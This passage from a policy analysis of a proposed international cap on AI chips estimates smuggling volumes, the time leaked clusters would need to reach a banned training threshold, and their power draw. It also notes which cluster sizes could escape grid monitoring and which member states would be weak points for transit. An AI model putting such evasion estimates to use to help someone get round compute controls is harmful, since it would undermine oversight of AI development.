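Transit would also become harder, because no member country would let companies order servers without a licence, as Malaysia and its neighbours did until November 2026. The new US licence rule for Southeast Asia is a small trial of this approach, but its effect on smuggling volumes isn't known yet. In Europe, refrigerant smugglers found new routes when one country began making more seizures. Chip smugglers would presumably look for the member state with the weakest inspections, and a licensed data centre there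 could act as the intermediary, as Malaysian pass-through companies have.

Europe's refrigerant quota also shows how much smuggling can weaken a cap. Estimates of the share of the planned cut that smuggling undid in 2018 range from about a seventh to 70%. But European smugglers could buy as much gas as they wanted from factories outside the quota. Under a worldwide cap, chip smugglers could get chips only from stock made before the cap, from licensed owners, or from producers in countries that hadn't joined.

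### How many chips it takes

Leaked chips matter much more when someone can combine them in one large cluster. A university with eight smuggled GPUs can run existing models or train small ones, but training a large model requires thousands of chips with fast connections between them.

MIRI's limits let us calculate how many leaked chips would be too many. An H100 can do 989 trillion calculations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that a training run uses about half of a chip's capacity. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned level of 10^24 calculations. It also shows their power use, based on Epoch AI's estimate that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per H100e.

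| H100e in one cluster | Where the number comes from | Time to reach 10^24 | Power | Share of OpenAI's computing power, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | MIRI's limit for unmonitored chips | 4 years | 24 kW | Under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | About 50 B300 servers | 23 days | 1.5 MW | 0.06% |
| 4,800 | Constant share, cap at one hundredth | 5 days | 7 MW | 0.3% |
| 48,000 | Constant share, cap at one tenth | 12 hours | 72 MW | 3% |
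| 480,000 | Everything smuggled in 2025 | About an hour | 720 MW | 28% |

*OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The times for the largest clusters are theoretical, since developers can't split such a small run across so many chips efficiently.*

The smallest leak in the earlier table, 4,800 H100e, is tiny compared with OpenAI's computing power, but if the chips were all in one building, they could pass MIRI's threshold in five days. In under three weeks, they could match the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 calculations. A thousand H100e could pass the threshold in about a month. Even a 3.4% leakage rate under the tightest cap would therefore be too high for a treaty with limits this strict, unless the chips were scattered or inspectors found them quickly.

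Scattered chips are much less useful. Those 4,800 H100e, divided among 300 sites, would come to 16 per site, which is within the legal limit. To stop people from linking such sites, MIRI's definition of a cluster also covers chips in separate places that work together, and it limits the total memory at each site.

A cap on output with a more modest aim, such as slowing the growth of the largest developers, could still work with more leakage. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading American developers, was using 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A leak of 48,000 H100e a year would be less than a tenth of that. Anyone who collected all the leaked chips could still train large models, but would be far behind the companies that had bought their chips before the cap.

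Larger clusters are also easier to find. Epoch AI's comparison of data-centre power with household use implies that 72 megawatts would supply about 57,000 American homes, and an unexplained load of that size would be hard to conceal from anyone monitoring the grid. A cluster of 1,000 H100e draws as much power as about 1,200 homes, which an ordinary factory might use. Clusters that matter for MIRI's threshold can therefore be small enough to hide, but one that could rival a leading developer would probably be too large.

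Better algorithms make smaller clusters more dangerous every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that pace, 4,800 H100e could do what takes about 130,000 today. They propose restricting AI research partly so that inspectors won't have to look for ever smaller clusters.

### The range

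With output capped at a tenth of the 2025 level, the calculation gives 19,000 to 1.3 million smuggled H100e a year, or 1% to 91% of new chips. The upper end isn't believable, because nine out of ten chips can't be diverted from a system with a few dozen places to watch. Smuggling could stay at 480,000 H100e a year only if one in three new chips were diverted, which also seems very unlikely. Tens of thousands a year is a more reasonable guess for new chips, because the smuggled share held roughly steady in 2024 and 2025 and most of the changes under a cap would make diversion harder. The number could be much lower if tracking worked as the proposals intend, but nobody has tried tracking on this scale.

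Undiscovered chips sold before the cap could easily exceed that flow. Every 1% of the 2025 stock that inspectors fail to find amounts to 200,000 H100e, more than four years of smuggling at 48,000 a year. Inspectors would miss only 20,000 if they found 99.9% of the stock, but a million if they found 95%, about as much as Meta's AI lab was using at the end of 2025. The estimate therefore depends most on the share of existing chips that inspectors could find, and that share matters more the later the cap begins. If the stock keeps growing at 3.3 times a year, it will reach about 66 million H100e by the end of 2026, and each missing 1% will be 660,000, as much as smugglers are thought to have taken into China in 2024 and 2025 together.
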